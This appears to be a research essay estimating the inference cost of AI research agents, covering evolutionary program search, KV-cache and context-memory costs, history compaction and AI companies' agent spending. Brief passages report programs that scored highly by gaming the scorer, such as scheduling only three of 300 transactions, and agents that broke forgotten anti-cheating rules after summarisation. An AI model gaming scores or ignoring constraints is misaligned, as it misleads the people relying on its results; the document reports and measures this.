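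Empirical results have no equivalent check. Kosmos generated the hypothesis that certain neurons lose a protective group of proteins as they age, and its developers found a similar pattern in a second dataset, from people with Alzheimer's disease. They were still testing the idea in the laboratory when they launched Kosmos in November 2025, and cheaper tokens do little to reduce the cost of laboratory work.

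## How much inference does evolutionary search use per discovery?

For some research problems, a computer can test any proposed answer without a laboratory or an expert reader. One circle-packing problem, for example, is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A short program can check that no circles overlap and add up the radii. Evolutionary search uses such a test to improve an answer over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

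A person first writes the scoring program and a simple starting program that produces some valid answer. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks one or more good programs from its population, the set of programs it has stored.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and a description of the problem.
3. A language model writes a new version, called a proposal or sample.
4. The scoring program runs the proposal and scores it.
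5. The system stores the proposal if it works, and from time to time drops weak programs.

The inference for one run is therefore

> number of proposals × tokens per proposal

Scoring the proposals uses no tokens, but it takes separate computing power. If each of 1,000 proposals runs for 100 seconds, scoring takes about 28 hours on one processor. Much of the search can happen during scoring, because a proposal may itself be a search program that tries millions of arrangements before it stops.

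### From a million samples to 150

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was the first well-known system of this kind. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it on the cap set problem, which asks how many points of a grid one can choose without any three lying in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. They put the number of samples at about a million, and only 4 of 140 runs, or one in 35, found the set. If the million is for one run and each sample took 1,000 tokens, the discovery took 35 billion tokens on average.

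AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's 2025 successor, uses stronger models and needs only thousands of samples. It can rewrite files of several hundred lines, while FunSearch changed 10 to 20 lines. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematics problems and reported the failures too. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most of the problems and improved on it for several.

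A cost is reported for only one problem, an inequality on which a cheap model beat the published bound for "a few USD". An expensive model needed about half as many calls, but its tokens cost 15 to 30 times as much, so it would have cost roughly 7 to 15 times as much overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the best constructions. Running 20 searches in parallel instead of two beat the published bound sooner but took more model calls in total.

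Sakana AI built ShinkaEvolve to need fewer samples. It rejects proposals that are nearly copies of earlier ones and learns which of several models produces the best improvements (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, *ShinkaEvolve*, 2025). It found a better circle packing than AlphaEvolve's after running 150 programs. That count excludes the rejected proposals, which also used tokens.

TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, uses many more samples and also trains the model on the problem it is trying to solve. In each of 50 rounds, the model writes 512 answers, and the system then adjusts its parameters to make answers like the best ones more likely. One run takes about

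> 50 × 512 × (3,000 prompt tokens + 16,000 output tokens) ≈ 490 million tokens

and costs about $500, including the training, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. For a 1955 problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, where a lower bound is better, people had reached 0.380927 and AlphaEvolve 0.380924. TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. It also wrote a program for an H100 chip that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a contest.

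When the same model wrote 25,600 independent answers without any training, its best bound on the Erdős problem was 0.380906, which also beats AlphaEvolve's. But its best program for the chip took 5,390 microseconds, four times as long as the human winner's.

### Five searches on one problem

Circle packing allows a rough comparison because most of these systems have tried it. ShinkaEvolve's developers give no token total in their main results, but it can be estimated from two other papers. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) reports 11 to 14 million tokens for 1,000 programs on the same problem. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026), Xu, Han and colleagues ran their own version of ShinkaEvolve on other problems and used about 22,000 tokens per program. At these rates, ShinkaEvolve's 150 programs would take 2 to 3 million tokens.

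The table's last two rows come from *FrugalEvo* (2026), which gave two systems $2 per run to spend on versions of GPT-5.6. OpenEvolve is an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve.

| Search | Programs | Tokens or cost | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record before AlphaEvolve | | | 2.634 |
| AlphaEvolve | thousands (typical) | | 2.635863 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 150 | 2–3 million (estimated) | 2.635982 |
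| TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B | 25,600 | 490 million (estimated) | 2.635983 |
| OpenEvolve, $2 limit | | $1.97 | 2.634206 on average, 2.635983 at best |
| ShinkaEvolve, $2 limit | | $1.97 | 2.630981 on average, 2.631285 at best |

AlphaEvolve improved the record by 0.07%, and ShinkaEvolve added another 0.005%. Differences in the last decimal place may be meaningless, because some systems allow the circles to overlap very slightly (*ThetaEvolve*, 2025).

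TTT-Discover used over a hundred times as many tokens as ShinkaEvolve to reach nearly the same answer, but it used a much smaller model. That model, Qwen3-8B, has about 8 billion parameters, so processing 490 million tokens takes about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, not counting training. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain does that much computation in roughly two hours.

By 2026, a $2 run could match the best known packing, but not reliably. With cheaper models and a $1 limit, neither system reached even the old record. The newer models' training data may also have included the published solutions, in which case these runs would cost less than a real discovery.

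### What each proposal costs

Developers usually compare search methods by their number of proposals, even though the number of tokens per proposal varies widely. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens in 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. A proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because its prompt contained earlier programs. An independent sample, which the model writes from the task description alone, used only 4,000 to 6,000.

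Giving both methods the same number of attempts therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens. When Oved and colleagues gave both the same number of tokens, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. It won by 23 to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible.

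These margins might grow with a bigger budget. The comparison stopped at 28 to 48 million tokens, when evolution was still improving and independent sampling had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of the number of samples did not improve the best circle packing, and it improved the best answers on the other four tasks by 0.4 to 3.6%.

Xu and colleagues counted tokens on 40 programming contest problems. Each method had 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 per problem, worth about $4.

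| Method | Programs tested | Tokens per program | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their version of ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 22,000 | 1,402 |
| Independent samples | 96 | 6,300 | 1,426 |
| Short rounds of revision | 54 | 11,000 | 1,560 |

In the last method, the model writes a program, sees its test results and revises it for up to six turns, then starts over without keeping a population of programs. So including test results in the prompt justified the extra tokens here, but including many earlier programs did not. Even with twice the budget, the ShinkaEvolve version scored 108 points lower than another revision method. ShinkaEvolve's developers had used it on such problems to improve programs that another agent had already written, a task that may suit it better.

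Evolutionary search can also be made cheaper while keeping its population. *TurboEvolve* (2026) requests several proposals in one call, so the model has to read the earlier programs only once for all of them. This cut the API cost by an average of 71% compared with OpenEvolve for the same number of programs.

### What 90 million input tokens bought

*AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares several search methods, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five tasks where the goal was to make a program run faster, each method could test at most 300 programs in six hours. The paper's own method, also called AIM, manages a list of research ideas instead of a population of programs. It groups and ranks the ideas, gives the chosen ones to parallel agents, checks their programs for cheating and records lessons for the next round. The table compares it with a simple evolutionary agent, AIRA-EVO.

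| Task | AIM: input / output tokens | AIM score | AIRA-EVO: input / output tokens | AIRA-EVO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Attention | 90.1 / 2.25 million | 90.5% | 0.5 / 2.20 million | 76.3% |
| Sorting | 121.1 / 1.34 million | 69.5% | 0.6 / 2.23 million | 66.7% |
| Encryption | 142.2 / 2.08 million | 66.4% | 0.8 / 2.39 million | 62.8% |
| Fourier transform | 70.6 / 1.64 million | 56.5% | 0.5 / 2.26 million | 56.2% |
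| Range search | 103.1 / 1.90 million | 52.1% | 0.8 / 2.15 million | 51.1% |

On Flash Attention, a calculation that language models use, AIM made 1,740 model calls and AIRA-EVO made 83. AIM averaged 52,000 input tokens and 1,300 output tokens per call, while AIRA-EVO averaged 6,000 input tokens and 27,000 output tokens. Total output was about the same for both, so nearly all of AIM's extra tokens were input.

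AIM used 34 times as many tokens overall as AIRA-EVO, but the difference in price is smaller. If an output token costs five times as much as a new input token, AIM costs about nine times as much. If, in addition, 90% of AIM's input comes from the cache at a tenth of the price, AIM costs two and a half times as much.

With the extra input, performance rose by 14 points on Flash Attention and by at most 4 on the other tasks. The gain of 0.3 points on the Fourier transform is smaller than the variation between runs. Choi and colleagues suggest that a wide search helps most when there are many possible approaches but few good ones, as on Flash Attention. In sorting, by contrast, the main algorithm is largely fixed and progress comes from details of the code.

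On one of five longer tasks, a tree-search agent scored 54.5% with 0.9 million input tokens, and AIM scored 53.5% with 372 million. The limits were on time and the number of programs tested, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the simpler agents would do with AIM's token budget.

### Why the human time is so uncertain

We can't time a person doing what TTT-Discover does, because no mathematician would write 25,600 programs to improve a bound in its fifth decimal place. We could only compare it with the time a specialist would take to find an equally good bound by other means, and nobody has the data to tell whether that is a week or a year. TTT-Discover used 12 million tokens ($12.50) per human hour if it is a 40-hour week, and 250,000 tokens ($0.26) if it is a 1,920-hour year.

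Contest problems are easier to convert to human hours because people work on them for a limited time and receive a score. If a contestant needs four hours to match the revision method's score, its 600,000 tokens come to 150,000 per human hour, or about $1. That is near the bottom of the range for METR's software tasks.

Failed and preliminary work can account for most of the inference used, as it can with AI-written papers. Counting only a successful FunSearch run in eight dimensions would underestimate the inference per discovery by a factor of 35. Xu and colleagues mention an agent whose reported budget excludes the eight-day search that produced its rules.

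People also do part of the work. Georgiev and colleagues needed up to a few hours on average to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve. At $60 an hour, three hours of setup would cost $180, many times the few dollars they spent on inference for their easy problem. But the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

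AlphaEvolve also did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one case, Georgiev and colleagues told it only how small a certain set of points could be, and it then found sets of about that size, which it had failed to do without the hint.

With FunSearch, people contributed after the search too. Its first result on the growth rate of cap sets raised the best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. About four fifths of the total gain came after they noticed the symmetry.

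Someone also has to check that high-scoring programs actually do the task. In Oved and colleagues' runs, the best program for scheduling 300 database transactions scored five times as high as the best independent sample because it scheduled only three transactions. After they excluded such programs, evolution's advantage on that task fell to 2–4%.

### Which problems suit this method

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best when a program can score answers efficiently, the score reflects small improvements, and people can supply an outline program in which only one part needs to change. AlphaEvolve relaxes the first and last of these conditions, since it can take hours to score a proposal and can rewrite whole files.

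Evolutionary search needs a score that rises gradually as solutions improve. In one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than the number of touching cylinders, because it also rewarded arrangements that were nearly right. Proving a theorem is a poor fit because it is unclear how to score a partly correct proof.

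Small changes must also keep leading to better answers. This may explain evolution's large advantage on the Heilbronn problem, and why AdaEvolve, another evolutionary system, scored 83% on a task of choosing training data, where AIM scored 62%. Choi and colleagues suspect that success on the data task depended on fine-tuning a single recipe.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve was best at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. An ecologist who wants to know why a bird population is shrinking can't use it either, unless she can write a program that scores explanations.

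## What does a long project's memory add to the cost?

Evolutionary search stores its progress in a population of programs, so each proposal can start almost from scratch. Most research requires more memory of earlier work. An ecologist in her fifth month has to know which sensor was faulty in the second and which explanations she has already ruled out. A language model retains nothing between calls, so an agent has to send the history it needs with every call. This history, called the context, grows with the project, as AlphaLab's did.

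### Reading and writing

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip reads all the input tokens at once. In the second, called decoding, it writes the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Epoch AI estimates how long each stage takes with a simple rule:

> time = the larger of the time for arithmetic and the time for moving data

The rule works because a chip can do both at once. Epoch AI applies it to Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. If 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, its formulas give these times:

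| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 800,000 tokens | 100 ms | 1 ms | 100 ms |
| Writing 100,000 tokens | 30–50 ms | 920 ms | 920 ms |

Writing a token takes about 70 times as long as reading one, although the FLOP rule counts the same number of operations for both. Each time the rack writes one token for each user, it has to move all of the model's parameters from memory to the processors. It does this 1,000 times when writing but only once when reading. This helps explain why providers charge several times more for output than for input.

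When a rack serves more users at once, they share the time it takes to move the parameters. But the rack also has to move each user's history separately. In the example, these histories are short and take only 50 of the 920 milliseconds. Long histories take most of the time, and *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that adding users then no longer helps.

### The size of the KV cache

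The chip doesn't store the history as text. For every token, each layer of the model computes a key, which later tokens use to find relevant material, and a value, which holds the material itself. The KV cache stores these keys and values so that the chip doesn't have to compute them again. *HBF Sucks?* (2026) gives the standard formula for its size:

> bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

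The 2 is for the key and the value. Heads are parallel copies of the attention step, and the head size is how many numbers each one stores. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and each number usually takes 2 bytes. That makes 131,072 bytes per token, tens of thousands of times the size of the four characters of text the token stands for.

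The table shows how this affects one H100 chip with 80 GB of memory. The model's parameters take up 16 GB, leaving 64 GB for caches. The last column assumes that the chip moves 3,000 GB per second, the figure in *VeriCache* (2026), and that moving data is the only limit.

| Context per agent | KV cache per agent | Agents that fit on the chip | Tokens written per second, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
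| 10,000 tokens | 1.3 GB | 48 | 1,800 |
| 100,000 tokens | 13 GB | 4 | 175 |
| 1 million tokens | 131 GB | none | |

An agent with ten times as much history uses about ten times as much of the chip for every token it writes. *AgentPerfBench* (2026) puts the limit for an 80 GB chip at about 14 agents with 32,000 tokens each, close to the 15 that the formula gives for Llama.

### How re-reading multiplies tokens

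Suppose an agent makes 500 calls to the model, and each call adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning, actions and results to its history. The project creates 1 million new tokens. But the first call sends 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last a million, so the total input is

> 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) ≈ 250 million tokens

The total grows with the square of the number of calls, so doubling a project's length quadruples the tokens processed. If the agent clears its history every 100 calls and continues from a short summary, the total is about 50 million tokens and then grows only in proportion to the project's length.

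Real sessions follow this pattern. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded coding agents that made an average of 157 calls per session and added 429 tokens per call. Their average context was 32,700 tokens, so a session processed about 5.1 million input tokens to add 67,000 new ones.

Caching makes most of this re-reading cheap, because the provider keeps the KV cache between calls. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens instead of $8. Under the general rule in Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text in the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input price, or $10 per million tokens. The table leaves out the summaries and the output, which costs the same with or without caching.

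| History | Input tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in full | 250 million | $2,000 | $60 |
| Cleared every 100 calls | 50 million | $400 | $20 |

If the 500 calls replaced 20 hours of human work, the conversion factor for the full history would be 50,000 tokens per human hour counting only new tokens, and 12.5 million counting all tokens. The input would cost $100 per human hour without caching and $3 with it.

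Anthropic charged a tenth of the input price for cached tokens until September 2026, when it cut that charge by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). At the old rate, re-reading the full history would cost $200 instead of $50.

### When caching fails

Caching doesn't change the model's input, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. But it only works if the new input starts with exactly the same text as the old one, as *Silent and Costly* (2026) explains. If a program puts the current time at the top of every prompt, the provider has to process everything again.

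*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much caching saves for agents that answer research questions by searching the web. With the best settings, caching cut the cost by 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by about 80% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the savings came from caching a fixed set of instructions 10,000 tokens long, so the results are weak evidence of what caching would save for agents whose history is far longer than their instructions.

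Caches also expire. Anthropic keeps them for five minutes, or for an hour at twice the input price, and experiments often take longer. The agent that designed an image-recognition network over ten weeks used an average of 24 chip-hours for each change it tested, so most of its training jobs probably outlasted a one-hour cache. If an agent on Fable 5.2 resumes work after its cache has expired, storing a 200,000-token history again costs $2, compared with $0.04 to read it from a live cache. DeepSeek keeps the main part of the cache on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

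### Hiding and summarising old text

Even a perfectly cached history eventually exceeds the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. Recent Claude models have a window of a million tokens, which the agent in the example reaches on its last call. A shorter history may be cheaper long before that point.

Most of a coding agent's history is tool output, such as file contents and test results. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, put its share at 84% of the tokens in an average step. They compared two ways of shortening the history on SWE-bench Verified. One hides all tool output older than ten steps, and the other has a model summarise the older steps. Each cell shows the share of problems solved and the cost per attempt.

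| Model | Full history | Old tool output hidden | Older steps summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Both methods roughly halved the cost, and for two of these models, neither lowered the solve rate. With reasoning turned on, Gemini's solve rate was nine percentage points lower when it worked from summaries. Its cost per solved problem still fell from $1.39 to $0.80, but the saving isn't worth it if Gemini can no longer solve the missed problems in any number of attempts.

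Hiding text also interferes with caching, because the provider must reprocess everything after the changed passage. In the 500-call example, hiding one old result at every call would mean processing about 20,000 tokens afresh each time, which costs $0.16, while re-reading the average half-million-token history from the cache costs $0.10. So at Fable 5.2's prices, an agent should make large, infrequent cuts to its history. OpenCode, an open-source program for running coding agents, removes old tool output only when this frees at least 20,000 tokens.

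Replacing an agent's history with a summary, which developers call compaction, doesn't always reduce the total number of tokens. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) tested small models with a context window of about 56,000 tokens and found that agents used the same number of tokens with and without compaction. The agents with compaction kept working on tasks that the others abandoned when their windows filled up. They also solved more tasks, so they used 13% fewer tokens per solved task.

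### What summaries leave out

A summary has to leave things out before anyone knows what will matter. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can have the same summary, so an agent working from the summary can't reliably answer later questions about how they differ. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), summaries were 90 to 99% shorter than the original, and agents spent extra tokens rediscovering what they had known.

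Benchmarks suggest that compacting earlier hardly matters for the best models. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents reproduce machine-learning papers, rebuild programs and train small models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did equally well with compaction at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers when it compacted at 260,000 tokens or more, but 0.38 at 160,000. Having a cheaper model write the summaries reduced GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but left Claude's unchanged. These scores come from only three papers with two runs each, so small differences mean little.

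The agents could forget earlier parts of the conversation and still continue because their work was on disk. After a summary, an agent can check its progress by opening its files, but if the summary omits an instruction that existed only in the conversation, the agent can't recover it. The program-building task had three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of them and the tenth left out two, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' statements about what to build and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

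This kind of loss is worse for research because an analysis that ignores a restriction such as "Don't use the readings from the north plot" looks just as finished as one that follows it. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 unusual rules in a simulated project and summarised the conversation repeatedly. The model kept 91% of the rules after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three, and it broke the forgotten ones without any sign of doubt. If a scientist has to notice this and repeat herself, that time counts toward *h*.

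### Notes, retrieval and sub-agents

An agent can instead keep its notes outside the context and look up what it needs. When Zahn and Chana summarised 2,000 facts about drugs to a thirty-seventh of their length, the model could answer only 40% of questions about them. With the facts in a database, it answered every question. A lookup cost $0.002, compared with $0.57 for putting 7,000 facts in the prompt. The $0.57 is close to the full input price, however. If caching cut that to a tenth, the database would be roughly 30 times cheaper than the prompt, rather than the reported 252 times.

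At Fable 5.2's prices, the margin can disappear. Re-reading a million tokens of notes from the cache costs $0.20 per call, the same as adding 20,000 new tokens to the cache. Retrieval therefore saves money only if it brings in less than about 2% of the notes at a time.

The agent also has to find the right notes. Many systems search by similarity of meaning, which fails when notes are nearly identical. On a set of facts built to be confusable, Zahn and Chana found that the top result was correct only 20% of the time. Exact lookup by name solved this for drug data. A lab notebook is harder because it may describe forty runs of one experiment that differ in a single setting, and the agent has to know which setting to ask about.

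Sub-agents avoid a long history by dividing the work. If five agents make 100 calls each, they process 50 million tokens in total, the same as one agent that clears its history four times, but they can work in parallel. Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand sub-agents. However, the lead agent receives only what each sub-agent includes in its report, so if one doesn't report a dead end, another may explore it again. Salle and colleagues left a comparison of sub-agents and compaction to future work, and without one we can't say which loses more information.

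### Making the cache itself smaller

Model developers can also shrink the KV cache by changing what it stores. At a context of a million tokens, *DeepSeek-V4* reports a cache about 2% as large as that of a common design. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores numbers in about 4 bits instead of 16 and lets groups of layers share one cache. It needs 890 bytes per token, while the company's first model needed 437 times as much. A million tokens take up 0.9 GB in V4.1-Flash, compared with 131 GB in the much smaller Llama.

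The same model also reads less of its cache. For each new token, a quick scoring step picks 512 stored entries, and the attention step uses only those and the most recent 128 tokens. Extending the context from 4,000 to a million tokens therefore raises the arithmetic per written token by only a quarter. However, the scoring step may miss an old remark that matters. DeepSeek reports little or no loss from the individual changes, and better overall results than with the previous model. But it also trained the new model on more data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compression.

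Compressing the caches of existing models helps most when a chip serves many users. In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, storing each cached number in 2 bits made decoding 1.25 times faster for one user and 4.82 times faster for 32 users. The gain is smaller with one user because most of the data the chip moves is then the model's parameters.

### A project that lasts months

A researcher's hour costs the same whether she draws on a week of experience or ten years of it. An agent that starts with an empty context is like METR's newcomers, who had to learn the code first.

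A software engineer's reading, conversation and inner speech come to an estimated 24,000 tokens per hour, or about 23 million over six months of work. No model in these studies accepts that much input. If one did, re-reading it from the cache at Fable 5.2's price would cost $4.60 per call. At 25 calls per human hour, as in the 500-call example, that is $115 per hour, more than many researchers earn. Condensing the 23 million tokens to one million would reduce this to $5 per hour.

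Nobody has measured how large a set of notes would have to be to replace what a researcher knows about her own project. The benchmarks can't measure this, because their tasks last hours and their goals never change. Zahn and Chana expect a year of an active project's experimental notes could easily exceed a million tokens, even without the reading and conversations behind them. A million tokens may still be plenty, since people also forget most of what they read.

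Further training could, in principle, put the project into the model's parameters, so that the agent too could recall it without processing extra tokens. So far this works poorly for specific facts. Zahn and Chana tested Titans, a neural network with a memory that learns as it runs, and found that it stored facts but couldn't retrieve them on demand.

### Why FLOP counts understate the cost

The rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter gives Llama-3.1-8B 16 billion FLOP per token at any context length. Epoch AI's formula, which adds attention, gives 21 billion at 10,000 tokens of context and 68 billion at 100,000. Computation per token therefore rises about threefold between those two lengths, while the chip's output falls tenfold. At 100,000 tokens the chip would do about 1% of the arithmetic it is capable of, far below the 15% forecasters assume, because its processors spend nearly all their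 time waiting for data.

Agents that pause between steps add another delay because the provider has to fetch their caches from storage. Wu and colleagues calculate that agents on DeepSeek-V3.2 need about 22 GB of cache for every 10^15 FLOP of reading. A typical server has eight chips and a storage link of up to 50 GB per second, which can supply enough data for 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, while eight H100s can perform 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. When the team also used the idle links of the servers that handle decoding, throughput rose by up to 87% with the same chips, model, tokens and FLOP count.

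Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newest chips worldwide could generate 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. With 128,000 input tokens, they could generate 500 million, 40 times fewer. Counting FLOP for both input and output tokens accounts for a 14-fold drop, while counting output tokens alone would show no drop at all. The rest comes from attention and data movement, which the simple rule leaves out. Epoch AI assumes that the chips process every request from the beginning, so throughput would fall less for agents with good caching. A forecaster who divides a company's FLOP by what a short-context worker needs will still overestimate the number of researchers it can run if each has to keep a project's history in context.

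Token prices don't fully reflect the extra hardware that long requests use. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000, although generating each token of the response to the longer request generally uses more of the hardware. As long as most customers send short requests, the price of a long project may therefore understate what it costs to serve.

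## How much inference do researchers at AI companies use?

AI companies can measure the cost of long research projects from their own usage records, and OpenAI has published some of its figures. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, at API prices, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. By October, the median had risen to $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which covers a second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives a figure of up to $23,000 a day for top researchers.

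METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for the NanoGPT speedrun. At that rate, eight hours of a person's work cost $1,200, half of the October median. OpenAI's researchers may well earn more. The inference probably costs OpenAI less than its list prices, but The Rundown AI points out that the company hasn't disclosed how much less. OpenAI's "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its records leave out some of their agent use.

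### From dollars a day to dollars per agent-hour

OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in August and, according to The Rundown AI, 5.7 eight-hour agent-workdays per researcher by October. The Rundown AI gives the overall increase as elevenfold, which implies a starting value of about 0.5. This fits OpenAI's earlier statement that before June its agents ran for less time in total than its people worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the August ratio as more than three days of "research output" per day of human work, but OpenAI had measured only running time.

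Dividing the average researcher's spending by this running time gives the cost of an agent-hour. The percentiles don't reveal the average, but they do set a minimum. Suppose $23,000 is the 90th percentile for October, as $7,000 was for August. The average is lowest if the bottom half of researchers used nothing, the next 40% used exactly the median and the top tenth used exactly $23,000:

> 0.5 × $0 + 0.4 × $2,400 + 0.1 × $23,000 = $3,260 per researcher per day

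Dividing by 5.7 × 8 = 45.6 agent-hours gives at least $71 per agent-hour.

| | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, per day | $600 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile, per day | $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Minimum average, per day | $940 | $3,260 |
| Agent-hours per researcher per day | 24.8 | 45.6 |
| Minimum cost per agent-hour | $38 | $71 |

This assumes that the spending and the running time cover the same people, days and tools. If $23,000 was one person's record instead of the 90th percentile, the October minimum falls to $1,200 a day, or $26 per agent-hour.

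An agent writing nonstop at 50 tokens per second would account for only $9 of the $71 an hour, because GPT-6 Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens. The rest probably pays for rereading long contexts, for faster and more expensive output, or for sub-agents whose running time isn't counted.

OpenAI engineer Peter Steinberger and two colleagues ran about 100 agents on an open-source project and used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*. The average request used 79,000 tokens, which shows how much rereading there can be. The average price was $2.16 per million tokens. An agent-hour cost $18 if all 100 agents ran around the clock, or $54 if they ran a third of the time. The three people used an average of $14,500 worth of tokens each per day, twice OpenAI's 90th percentile for August.

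### What an agent-hour achieves

An agent-hour uses about the same amount of inference whether the agent succeeds or fails. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, all without human intervention. These durations are a model's estimates of how long a person would take, and they have the usual problems of such estimates. Kahn, writing about the September figures, mistook "four to eight hours" for the agents' own running time.

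For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, the cost per researcher-hour depends on how long each attempt runs. If it runs for half an hour, the cost is

> $71 × 0.5 ÷ (0.46 × 3) ≈ $26

and if it runs for six hours, the cost is about $310. OpenAI hasn't published the running time per task in either report's headline figures, so $71 per agent-hour can't be turned into a cost per researcher-hour this way.

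The kind of task affects how many attempts an agent needs more than the task's length does. At the October success rates, if failures are independent, an agent needs 2.2 attempts per success on two-to-four-hour tasks and 2.9 on four-to-eight-hour tasks. But agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which means 1.3 attempts per success, and failed at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code (the software that runs trained models), which means four. A researcher who mostly needs her training runs watched gets far more for her $71 than one who works on inference code.

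Success rates on real work are also much lower than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal results with an extrapolation of METR's time horizons. In the extrapolation, the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks 26.7 hours long. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data, which is about 12 minutes. The same comparison with Google's data gives nine minutes.

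Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general capability score rather than measuring it. When he compares the same models, the gap shrinks to a factor of 33. Some of the remaining gap may arise because researchers give agents tasks that nobody could complete as described, or rescue failing attempts with one sentence of advice, but it is hard to explain a factor of 33 entirely this way. Conversion factors from METR's tasks are probably too low for this work, because they are based on success rates that agents don't reach on the tasks OpenAI's researchers give them.

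### How much research do the agents add?

A better approach is to estimate how much work the agents contribute, regardless of how long they run. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI surveyed 101 people on how much of their team they would give up in exchange for three months with frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If 40% is the most they would give up, six people with agents do as much as ten without. The agents then do the work of four people, which adds 5.3 hours of work to each of the six people's eight-hour days.

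METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, gives a second estimate. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's results on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration. If AI explains all of it, and progress is proportional to labour, agents add the work of 0.9 of a researcher for each human one, or 7.2 hours per eight-hour day.

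Progress also depends on chips and good ideas, so doubling labour may not double it. If progress grows only with the square root of labour, a 1.9-fold speedup takes 3.6 times the labour, so agents have to add 21 hours a day. The table divides OpenAI's minimum average of $3,260 by each figure.

| Basis | Hours of work added per researcher per day | Inference per added hour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's survey | 5.3 | $610 |
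| METR's 1.9, progress proportional to labour | 7.2 | $450 |
| METR's 1.9, progress as square root of labour | 21 | $160 |

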